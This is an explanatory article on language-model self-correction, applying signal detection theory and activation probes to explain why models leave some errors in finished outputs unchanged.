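# How language models detect errors in their finished outputs, and why they leave some unchanged

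## What happens when a model reviews finished text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. A model can also review text it has already finished, either when a user asks it to or when the software around it automatically requests a check. Researchers call this self-correction when the model improves its own answer, but mistakes often remain after the review.

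A model can leave an error in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the model's reply so far reads "The answer is 3." Tsui wrote that sentence into the reply, which meant the error's location and correction were known from the start. The model could have continued and corrected the error, but it ended its turn. When Tsui moved the same sentence into the user's message, the model replied that the sum is 2, so it could do the arithmetic.

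### Two ways of producing text

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. It does this in a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below, and the top layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Most chatbots generate text from left to right. The program computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text of L tokens is therefore a product in which each factor depends only on what came earlier:

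p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

A model's text is finished once the model produces the token that marks the end of its turn. The text stays in the context, which is everything the model reads when computing the next token, but the model cannot overwrite it. To correct "The answer is 3," the model has to add the new answer after it, either before ending the turn or in a new one, and the original sentence remains in the context.

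Diffusion language models work on many positions at once. LLaDA, the model in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), starts from a row of blanks, called masks, and fills them over repeated passes. In the standard version of this design, a filled position never changes again. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the model replace a filled-in token when a different token passes a set probability. LLaDA2.1 writes in blocks, and according to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), a block is finished when no masks remain and no further replacement passes the threshold. The block then becomes fixed context for the next one, although LLaDA2.1 also has a mode that reopens earlier blocks.

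Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) introduced DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that never has blanks, so the absence of blanks can't show that its text is finished. It begins with a canvas of 256 positions holding random tokens. On each pass, the model computes new probabilities for all 256 positions, and the program keeps the tokens where the model is most certain and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else. The process takes about 12 passes on average and at most 48. It stops early when the average uncertainty over the canvas is close to zero and the most likely token at every position is the same as on the previous pass. The canvas is then frozen, and it can still contain errors because confident, stable predictions can be wrong.

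Unlike a left-to-right model, DiffusionGemma can correct text it has already written, as long as that text has not yet been frozen. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues asked it how many perfect squares lie between 400 and 800, with the count first and then the list. The model wrote a wrong count, filled in the list, and changed the count to match on later passes.

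Such changes are rare, though. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) compared the first accepted token at each position with the final one, over 164 programming problems. In ordinary decoding, the two differed for 0.27% of tokens in DiffusionGemma and 2.80% in the small version of LLaDA2.1. Extra passes do not necessarily help. *Sumi* (2026) reports an experiment in which another diffusion model made up to seven additional passes over text it had already filled in. Most of these passes overwrote something, but the model usually changed a token and then changed it back. At most 1% of the final tokens differed, and accuracy did not change. A low edit rate alone does not show whether there was little to fix or the model left many errors unfixed.

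### Four steps in a review

It helps to take the review apart. Suppose the finished output reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

The first step is noticing the error, which here means only that the model responds differently to the wrong text than it would to the same text with the correct number, 13. The difference may appear in the model's reply, such as a verdict of "invalid", or only in its activations.

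The model then has to locate the error. The number 16 appears twice, and the mistake arises at the first. The last sentence, about Jane, repeats it, so a model that singles out that sentence has found a result of the mistake rather than its source.

The model then either keeps the text or changes it. A left-to-right model may keep it by ending its turn, without any visible deliberation. In LLaDA2.1, a numerical threshold determines which happens.

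Finally, the model has to correct the error, which here means writing 13 in both places. Changing 16 to 15 would still leave the number wrong, and correcting only one of the two numbers would make the text contradict itself.

Most published schemes have two or three of these steps. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) borrow a division from educational psychology between detecting an error and correcting it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adds localization between the two. Schemes tend to merge the decision with the steps next to it, but Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, treats whether to give the user the first answer or a possible second one as a separate problem.

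How well a model detects its errors is a poor guide to how well it corrects them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems and collected their wrong solutions. Li then asked each model in one prompt whether its solution was correct, and in another to check and fix it. GPT-3.5 labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions (81.5%) as incorrect but fixed only 45. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 15 of its 148 as incorrect but fixed 43.

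Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it reported, probably because asking a model to check a solution leads it to solve the problem again. The new attempt is sometimes right whether or not the model noticed an error in the old one. So the later of the four steps don't always depend on the earlier ones. The GPT-3.5 figure is hard to interpret because Li does not report how often the models called correct solutions incorrect, and a model that calls nearly everything incorrect would also score well on wrong solutions.

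Researchers disagree somewhat about the main obstacle to self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the earlier literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that the bottleneck is feedback, meaning the model's judgement of what is wrong with its answer. Tao and colleagues found that the bottleneck varied with the task and the model. Their result seems the safer guide, given how much Li's models differ.

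### Why an error may stay

When "5 + 8 = 16" comes through a review unchanged, at least five explanations are open.

- There is no signal of error. Neither the model's behaviour nor its activations separate the wrong sum from a right one.
- There is a signal, but it does not reach the decision. Somewhere in the network 16 and 13 look different, and the part that settles the reply does not use this.
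- The criterion for editing is high. The evidence of error arrives, but the model needs more of it before it changes anything.
- The model cannot repair the error. It registers that 16 is wrong and has nothing better to put there.
- It was chance. On another run with the same input the model would have fixed the sum.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for the second explanation in *The Validation Gap*, which traces how four small models judge sums of this kind. The models compute 5 + 8 mainly in their higher layers, but they judge the written sum in the middle layers, before the right result is fully available. That judgement relies heavily on checking whether the numbers in the text agree with one another. Such a check can catch "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," but it gives much less evidence of an error when both numbers are 16. The study covered only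 very small models and single-digit additions, so larger systems may work differently, but it shows that a model can compute the right answer and still judge the wrong one without using it.

The outcome of a review rarely shows which explanation is correct. In one of Zhang's runs, a model called OLMo-3-7B answered 1,319 mathematics problems and was then told to reply KEEP or CHANGE. It had 533 right answers both before and after the review, because every readable first answer stayed. The model explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and the experiment's rule defaulted to KEEP another 432 times. Well over 700 wrong answers survived. A very high criterion for changing an answer would produce this pattern, and so would the complete absence of any signal that an answer was wrong. For the 432 defaults, the experiment's procedure is also part of the cause.

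Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, show a milder form of the same tendency. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the passages in which such models look back at a candidate answer confirm it. Many of those answers were right and needed no change.

Readers can easily underestimate how much chance affects which errors a model corrects. Tao and colleagues had five models answer multiple-choice mathematics questions and then revise their answers, with ten runs of each. For four of the models, revising was statistically no better than answering afresh, and the fifth got slightly worse. Human annotators who also answered and then revised improved from 83% to 88% correct. Someone who looked at a single run from one model would see some errors corrected and others left alone, and might try to explain a difference that was mostly random.

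### Two meanings of noise

An obvious question about an unchanged error is whether it was "just noise", and the word has two unrelated meanings here.

Sampling noise is the variation between runs on the same input. It occurs because programs usually draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. Tsui used temperature 0 to exclude sampling noise, so an error that remains at that setting is not the result of an unlucky draw.

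The other meaning is random corruption, which is used in training. To teach LLaDA2.1 to edit, Bie and colleagues replaced correct tokens with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and trained the model to restore the originals. DiffusionGemma's training works on a similar principle. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, illustrates the problem with a sentence in which "capital" has been replaced by "banana". The model learns to correct obvious errors like this one, but the errors it makes in use are mostly plausible, such as a wrong digit in a calculation or a wrong name of the right type. If it leaves a wrong digit unchanged, this mismatch between training and use may be the cause, and running it again will not necessarily change the result.

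In a single pass, DiffusionGemma draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and refills undecided positions with random vocabulary tokens. Both sources of randomness can be called "noise", so anyone who attributes an error in such a system to noise needs to specify which one they mean.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The modern debate began in October 2023, when Huang, Chen and colleagues tested self-correction without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4 initially solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems, but its accuracy fell to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once and 89.0% after a second review. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed another try, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

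That is a reasonable reading, but a drop in accuracy has two ingredients: errors left standing and correct answers spoilt. Zhang writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − Acc₀) · RecoveryRate − Acc₀ · HarmRate

where Acc₀ is the accuracy before the review, RecoveryRate the share of wrong answers it repairs and HarmRate the share of right answers it ruins. Take a model that starts at 95%. If it repairs half of its errors it gains 2.5 points, and if it spoils just 3% of its correct answers it loses 2.85. The review makes things worse overall even though the model fixed every second mistake.

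Later results are more mixed than Huang's. Zhang found that review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of open-weight model and task. But Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the school mathematics test, even though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

The remedy for an unchanged error depends on why the model left it unchanged. If the model has no internal signal of the error, it needs outside information, such as the result of a search or of running its code. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works when such feedback is reliable. If the signal exists but doesn't reach the decision, more information doesn't address the problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues fed activations from the higher layers back into lower ones, which made their models much better at detecting wrong sums. If the model detects the error but can't repair it, it needs a better method of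 solving the problem, perhaps a calculator, rather than stronger instructions to look for mistakes.

The usual way to reduce chance errors is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2% this way, with nine answers per problem and no review.

Telling a model to be readier to change its answer may not fix a high criterion, although this looks like the easiest of the five problems to treat. Zhang compared five review instructions on 11 models, using yes-or-no reading questions and holding the first answers fixed. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. The more forceful instructions to switch produced more changes, but more of the additional changes were from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

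## Measuring error detection apart from willingness to edit

A model that changes more answers, as Zhang's models did under forceful instructions, will fix some errors whether or not it has detected them. The share of errors corrected therefore depends on both how well the model distinguishes wrong text from correct text and how readily it edits any text. To separate the two, an experimenter also has to count how often the model edits outputs that were already correct.

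Psychologists have long used signal detection theory for problems like this, and it suits proofreading well. *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement* (2026), a comparison of office chairs, used it to score the proofreading of people sitting in them. Correcting a misspelled word counted as a hit, and changing a correctly spelled word counted as a false alarm.

### Sensitivity and criterion

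When a model reviews its outputs, the hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs it edits, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs it edits.

Suppose that each output gives the model some amount of evidence of error, which a single number can express. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct statements look odd. The model edits whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same width, H and F are enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

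d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The same difference in percentage points is larger on this scale near the ends, so the step from 2% to 7% is more than four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%.

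The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves. At d′ = 0, the model edits wrong and correct outputs equally often. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means the model is biased toward leaving outputs unchanged. Some papers treat "correct" as the signal to detect, which reverses the sign of c.

### Two models that edit the same number of errors

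Take two models that each review 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones. Both edit 30 of the wrong outputs.

| | Wrong outputs edited | Correct outputs edited | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Model B | 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

For model A, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives the values in the table. Model A detects errors but has a high threshold for editing. Model B barely detects them, and edits wrong and correct text at nearly the same rate.

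If model A's threshold were moved to the midpoint (c = 0) and its sensitivity stayed the same, it would edit about 78% of wrong outputs and 22% of correct ones. At the same threshold, model B would edit 53% of wrong outputs and 47% of correct ones, so making it more willing to edit would mostly do more damage.

Whether model A should move its threshold is a separate question. Suppose it reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and that editing always repairs a wrong output and spoils a correct one. At its current threshold, it would repair 15 outputs and spoil 19. At the midpoint, it would repair 39 and spoil 211.

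*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for people who check AI-assisted work. The best threshold lies where the evidence is β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, with

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (loss from editing a correct output ÷ gain from editing a wrong one)

When the bell curves have equal width, c = ln β ÷ d′. For model A, with 95% of outputs correct and equal stakes, the best c is about 1.92, so the model should edit even less than it does.

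### A real model with a high criterion

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, comes close to model A. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had it answer about 7,200 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones. They report a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, which becomes +1.34 here because they count "correct" as the signal and this section counts errors.

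Gemma's verdicts on its answers did not always match its later edits. When it gave a second answer, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted.

A model that often fails to correct its wrong answers has good reason to leave answers unchanged, so Gemma's apparent reluctance to edit, with a criterion (c) of 1.34, may be reasonable. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time, and with equal stakes the formula puts the best c at about 0.67. But only about a third of its changes to wrong answers produced a right one. If rejecting a wrong answer gains a third as much as rejecting a right one loses, the best c rises to about 1.33. The close match with Gemma's criterion may well be a coincidence, and the experiment did not test whether Gemma takes the chance of a failed correction into account.

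### Can willingness change on its own?

The two numbers are useful only if a model's readiness to edit (c) can change while its sensitivity (d′) stays the same. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this by asking six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Telling a model that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, changed c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The two measures are therefore approximately separable, although changing the stated percentage produced a statistically reliable change in d′ in 28 of 72 comparisons.

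In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the related decision of whether a model should act at all, for example by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

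They also trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose activations had been steered towards acting. This training shifted their criterion but produced no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose where a model had been too cautious and tended to fall where it had been too ready to act.

A model can also seem reluctant to act because it is biased toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". For four of the models, most of the apparent caution was a bias toward answering "No", but the other twelve stayed cautious. Researchers could easily apply the same check to a model's review of its own answer by asking both whether the answer is correct and whether it is wrong.

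Earlier work found that wording affects error detection. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, asked 12 models to find errors in 900 responses that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B had written and experts had labelled. Putting the "error" option first raised recall (the hit rate) by 16.0 points with one phrasing and 27.2 with another. Asking models to "detect errors" rather than to evaluate whether the response was valid raised it by 16.9 points. The effects behind these averages were very uneven, and recall hardly changed for the strongest models of the time.

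Ranking models by recall can also put them in the wrong order. On a fact-checking task in that study, 62.9% of GPT-4's responses contained errors. Llama 2 70B flagged 83.2% of the faulty responses, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 flagged 6.8%. But every response that GPT-4 flagged was wrong, compared with only 62.4% of those that Llama flagged, which is about the same as if Llama had flagged responses at random.

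GPT-4's sensitivity, d′, can't be calculated directly because its false-alarm rate was 0 and z(0) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so H becomes (hits + 0.5) ÷ (errors + 1). With this correction, GPT-4 has a d′ of roughly 0.9 and a c of roughly 1.9, while Llama's d′ is near zero. These estimates are rough because the published rates are averages over four prompts.

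### Why temperature is a poor way to shift the criterion

Temperature seems like a convenient way to adjust willingness to edit. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea in 168,000 trials, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each answering 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the measure of evidence that the answer was right.

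Raising the temperature changed both the criterion and how well this evidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli measured the separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance rose by 7 to 15 percentage points between temperatures 0.1 and 2.0, depending on the model and the set of questions. A shift in the criterion alone should have left it unchanged.

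The models had not become more knowledgeable, since accuracy fell in every case. For the base version of Llama 3 on trivia questions, accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. A higher temperature changes which answer the model writes as well as how widely the probabilities spread, so the experimenter is comparing different texts. The scoring was also rough, and a human spot check put the rate of missed matches with the accepted answers at 30.1%. Cacioli argues that this affects absolute sensitivity more than the comparison between temperatures.

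In the same study, instructions were no better at changing the criterion alone. A system prompt that urged caution barely moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Laubrock had more success with prompts, probably because the models there judged fixed texts and the prompt changed only the stated odds. That design also seems better for studying how models review their outputs. The experimenter would keep the finished output the same and vary the stated probability that it contains an error.

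### Ruling out chance

To find out whether a model left an error unchanged by chance, an experimenter can repeat each item with the same input and temperature and count how often the model fixes the error.

Suppose that in 20 runs a model fixes one error 6 times and never fixes another. The model can fix the first error, so chance partly explains the runs that left it unchanged. Chance is a very poor explanation for why the second was never fixed. If the model's true rate of fixing it were also 30%, the probability of all 20 runs leaving it unchanged would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

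A model that fixes an error in 0 of 20 runs may still fix it occasionally. If it fixes the error 5% of the time, it will leave it unchanged in all 20 runs more than a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 0 of 20 rules out only fix rates above about 14%. In a large set of errors, a few will also have extreme results by chance. Among 1,000 errors that the model fixes 30% of the time, about one should still go unfixed in all 20 runs.

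Repeated runs show whether a model fixes the same errors each time, which can't be determined from the overall hit rate. If a model has a hit rate of 30% on 100 errors, it might fix the same 30 in every run, or it might fix each error in 30% of runs. Running the review again can help only in the second case.

Kumaran and colleagues used temperature 0 to rule out chance in sampling, but results at that setting don't show how close a model was to fixing an error. An error that the model would fix in 45% of ordinary runs can go unfixed at temperature 0, just like one it would never fix.

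More runs on the same items cannot make up for having too few items. Model A edited two of 100 correct outputs, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, its d′ would be about 0.95 instead of 1.53. Model B's d′ of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.19, so Model B may not detect errors at all.

### The baseline of answering again

A model may fix an error during review just by solving the problem again, so review has to be compared with plain regeneration, in which the model gets the original question without its old answer or a request to review it.

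A model can get a fairly high d′ by regenerating its answers without seeing the old ones, because models tend to answer easy questions the same way each time and vary more on the ones they get wrong. Suppose a new answer differs from the old one in 60% of the wrong cases and 10% of the correct ones. Counting those differences as edits gives a d′ of 1.53, the same as model A's. A review is therefore evidence that the model noticed errors only to the extent that its d′ is higher than the d′ from regeneration.

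Self-repair often does no better than blind resampling. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared the two in code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Blind resampling had the highest pass rate in the two smaller models and was statistically tied with the best method in the largest. Real feedback from running the code was not significantly better at any size than placebo feedback, which told the model nothing useful about its program. The smaller models' pass rates were 6 to 7 points lower when they saw their own failed program with placebo feedback than when they started afresh.

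*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gave each method the same number of generated tokens. None was significantly better than repeated sampling, and six results were significantly worse, all from methods that ask a model to judge or rewrite its own output. The confidence intervals were wide enough that modest benefits remain possible. Both studies used small models. They measured whether the whole procedure succeeded, so a model may have noticed errors that it then failed to repair.

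Researchers can hold question difficulty constant by planting errors. If the same answer appears once with a wrong digit and once with the right one, difficulty cannot produce the difference between H and F.

### When a model edits nothing, or everything

The formulas are of little use when a model keeps or changes almost every answer. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B kept every readable first answer, right or wrong, so H and F were both 0. The log-linear correction gives a d′ of about −0.1, but that value reflects only how many answers were right and how many were wrong. In a word game from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

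Comparisons of d′ can mislead when even one of its two components, the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, is at its limit. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. They recognised all of their own pairs, so the differences in d′ between models came entirely from false alarms, in which a model identified a given pair as its own.

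Asking a model for a graded answer, such as a confidence rating, partly separates error detection from willingness to edit, because the experimenter can decide afterwards what rating counts as detecting an error. A model that never edits may still express less confidence in its wrong answers. Making the model choose between a wrong version and a corrected one also avoids the effect of its reluctance to edit.

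In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) used meta-d′, which works much like d′ but applies to a model's confidence in its own answers. They picked a high confidence level, such as 90% of the scale, and compared how often the model's confidence exceeded it for right and wrong answers. If confidence carries no information about correctness, meta-d′ is 0.

The scale affected the result. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, six models used a few round numbers, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. A scale of 0 to 20 gave a higher meta-d′ for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. It rose from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3-30B and from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2. A low score on such a test may therefore partly reflect how a model uses numbers.

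### What can distort the estimates

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves have the same width, but Cacioli found different widths in all 42 conditions. The evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, and the mismatch was larger in the two instruction-tuned models than in the base model. Unequal widths affect predictions about what a model would do with a different threshold. At the point where misses and false alarms are equally common, the equal-width formula gives model A a hit rate of 78%. If one of its curves were about 1.7 times as wide as the other, as is typical of those instruction-tuned models, the hit rate could be 86% or 67%, depending on which curve was wider. Measuring at several thresholds shows whether the equal-width formulas are safe to use.

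The definition of a hit also matters. The one used here includes replacing one wrong answer with another, even though the edit may have nothing to do with the actual mistake. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-review by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it in 56.1% of cases, replaced it with a different wrong answer in 28.1%, and identified the wrong problem in another 9.8%.

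Counting only successful repairs creates a different distortion, because when a model changes a wrong answer, the new answer is often wrong too. The repair rate leaves out these changes, but every change to a right answer spoils it and is counted. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Stav and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about 20% of its wrong answers and spoilt about 38% of its right ones. In the formula, these rates give a negative d′, as though the model were better at picking out right answers to change than wrong ones. Tao and colleagues report how often models revise wrong and correct answers, and such rates suit the formula better.

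Some edits improve the score without correcting a substantive error. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that format repair can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models, for example when a review reformats an answer that the scoring program previously could not read.

Finally, some errors are harder to detect than others. Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma verify wrong answers it had not written. Its d′ rose from 2.57 for plausible answers to 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question, while its criterion fell from 0.78 to 0.14. Cacioli found a similar gap in the probabilities that models assign to answers. These probabilities separated correct answers from randomly chosen wrong ones well, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4, but mostly failed to separate correct answers from the models' own wrong answers.

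A mixture of easy and hard errors can look like reluctance to edit. Suppose that 29 of model A's 100 errors are obvious and it edits them all, but it can't distinguish the other 71 from correct text. It would edit about 2% of those 71, so its totals would again be about 30% of errors and 2% of correct outputs. But if it became ready enough to edit 22% of correct outputs, its hit rate would rise to only 45%, not the predicted 78%. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart only by measuring H separately for obvious and plausible errors, or by making the model readier to edit and seeing which errors it then fixes.

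## Whether a model's activations register the error

OLMo-3-7B kept every readable first answer in Zhang's study, so its edits can't show how well it separates wrong answers from correct ones. Its activations might still differ between the two kinds of answer, which would mean the model has some information about its errors even though it changed nothing. Researchers look for such differences with probes.

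### Training and scoring a probe

To train a correctness probe, a researcher collects texts that are known to be right or wrong, runs the model over each one, and records the activations at one layer and one token position, often the last. This gives a list h of a few thousand numbers per text. The most common probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

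p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. A probe has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit those examples by chance. Researchers therefore score it on held-out texts, which were not used to train it.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong text a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Suppose three wrong texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of a wrong and a correct text, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about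 0.89.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it is another way of writing d′:

AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the reverse of the function z. Model A's d′ of 1.53 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86, and model B's 0.15 to 0.54.

Researchers train probes for many other properties, such as whether a sentence belongs to the user's turn or the model's, and use probes on diffusion models too.

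### How four small models check a sum

A probe reads activations without changing them. Bertolazzi and colleagues also changed the activations, and this showed that their models check a written sum in the middle layers, before the correct result is available.

Each problem had two versions, one with a correct solution and one with a single wrong number, either in the sum or in the final sentence about Jane's apples. The model had to say whether each solution was valid, and a pair counted only if the model judged both versions correctly. Average accuracy ranged from 59% to 99% across the four models.

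The researchers then estimated how much the verdict would shift if each individual connection between the model's components carried activations from the other version of the problem. For each sentence pattern, 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely.

Several of these connections involve attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another. One head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B compares digits. In "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," it links the 1 in 16 to the 1 in 13, but not the 6 to the 3. It links both digits when the two numbers match, whether both are 13 or both are 16. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such components consistency heads and found them in all four models.

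As expected, all four models struggled when the same wrong number appeared twice. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of such pairs correctly, mostly because it called the wrong solutions valid. The researchers then replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a problem in which only the sum was wrong. This alone changed many of the verdicts, so the heads influence the judgement.

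All four models predicted the correct sum every time, but a probe could decode it only from the higher layers.

In the last experiment, the researchers moved the result to where the check could use it. After a model reads "5 + 8 = 1", its upper layers compute the next digit, which should be 3. They took the layer 22 activations at that point and added them to layer 1 at the next position, where the text has a 6. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy on problems where only the sum was wrong did not fall much.

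The check could therefore use the right result once it was available early enough. Working a problem out again in writing may also help because it puts "13" in the text, where it is available to even the lowest layers.

### Probes on a model's own errors

Those errors were planted, but Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied mistakes that Gemma 2 2B made itself when adding three-digit numbers. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another the first digit of the right answer. Both were about 90% accurate in the last layers, on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong.

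If the two predictions disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Error detectors built on this idea, and others trained directly on correctness, were mostly more than 90% accurate on plain sums. On sums within written solutions to word problems, they were 80% to 90% accurate.

The second probe does not seem to be doing the addition itself. The numbers to be added were readable with 88% to 100% accuracy as early as layer 5, so a probe that added them should have found the right answer well before the later layers, where it first became readable. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result that the model fails to turn into a correct answer.

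They also tried using the detector to get the model to correct its errors. It flagged 200 of 685 steps in the word problems, and 178 of those were wrong. The program then added a message that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. With the best wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left unchanged all 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged. Firmer wording did slightly worse.

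In this experiment, the program detected the error, located it and triggered another attempt, so the 157 errors that remained were failures of repair. The correct first digit could often be read from the activations, which shows that a readable signal may be of little use to the model.

The probe at the equals sign makes a prediction, because the model has not yet written the answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing review by probing the activations at the last token of a complete solution to a mathematics problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.956 on 200 held-out problems. The model's stated confidence was far less informative, averaging 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones on a scale of 1 to 5.

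Results for other model sizes were erratic. The AUROC was 0.977 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but only 0.669 for the 7B version. Both figures come from cross-validation on 100 problems, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the probe on four fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest. They also used these scores to choose the best layer, which tends to inflate them slightly. Of these two models, they tested only the 7B on separate problems, where its AUROC was 0.737.

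In the 72B result, the probe may have detected unfinished solutions rather than mathematical errors. The 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model and 62% for the 7B model. The settings limited written reasoning to 512 tokens, and a large model that writes long solutions could have run out of space. A probe can easily recognise an unfinished solution, even if the mathematics in it is correct. This explanation fits the results for the standard Qwen2.5 models, in which the two that solved the most problems (7B and 14B) also had the lowest AUROCs.

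Token limits can have effects of this size. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that 60.6% of one model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct.

### Probes on planted errors

Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the wrong and correct texts answer the same question. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, did this with 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, for instance a number off by one, or a number ten times too large, and probed the activations as the model went on to the next step.

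The AUROC was at least 0.98 in all five set-ups, which used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It hardly changed when the researchers held out whole problems, so the probe had not simply memorised them. When they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever type they held out, so the probe probably did not rely on the look of one kind of mistake.

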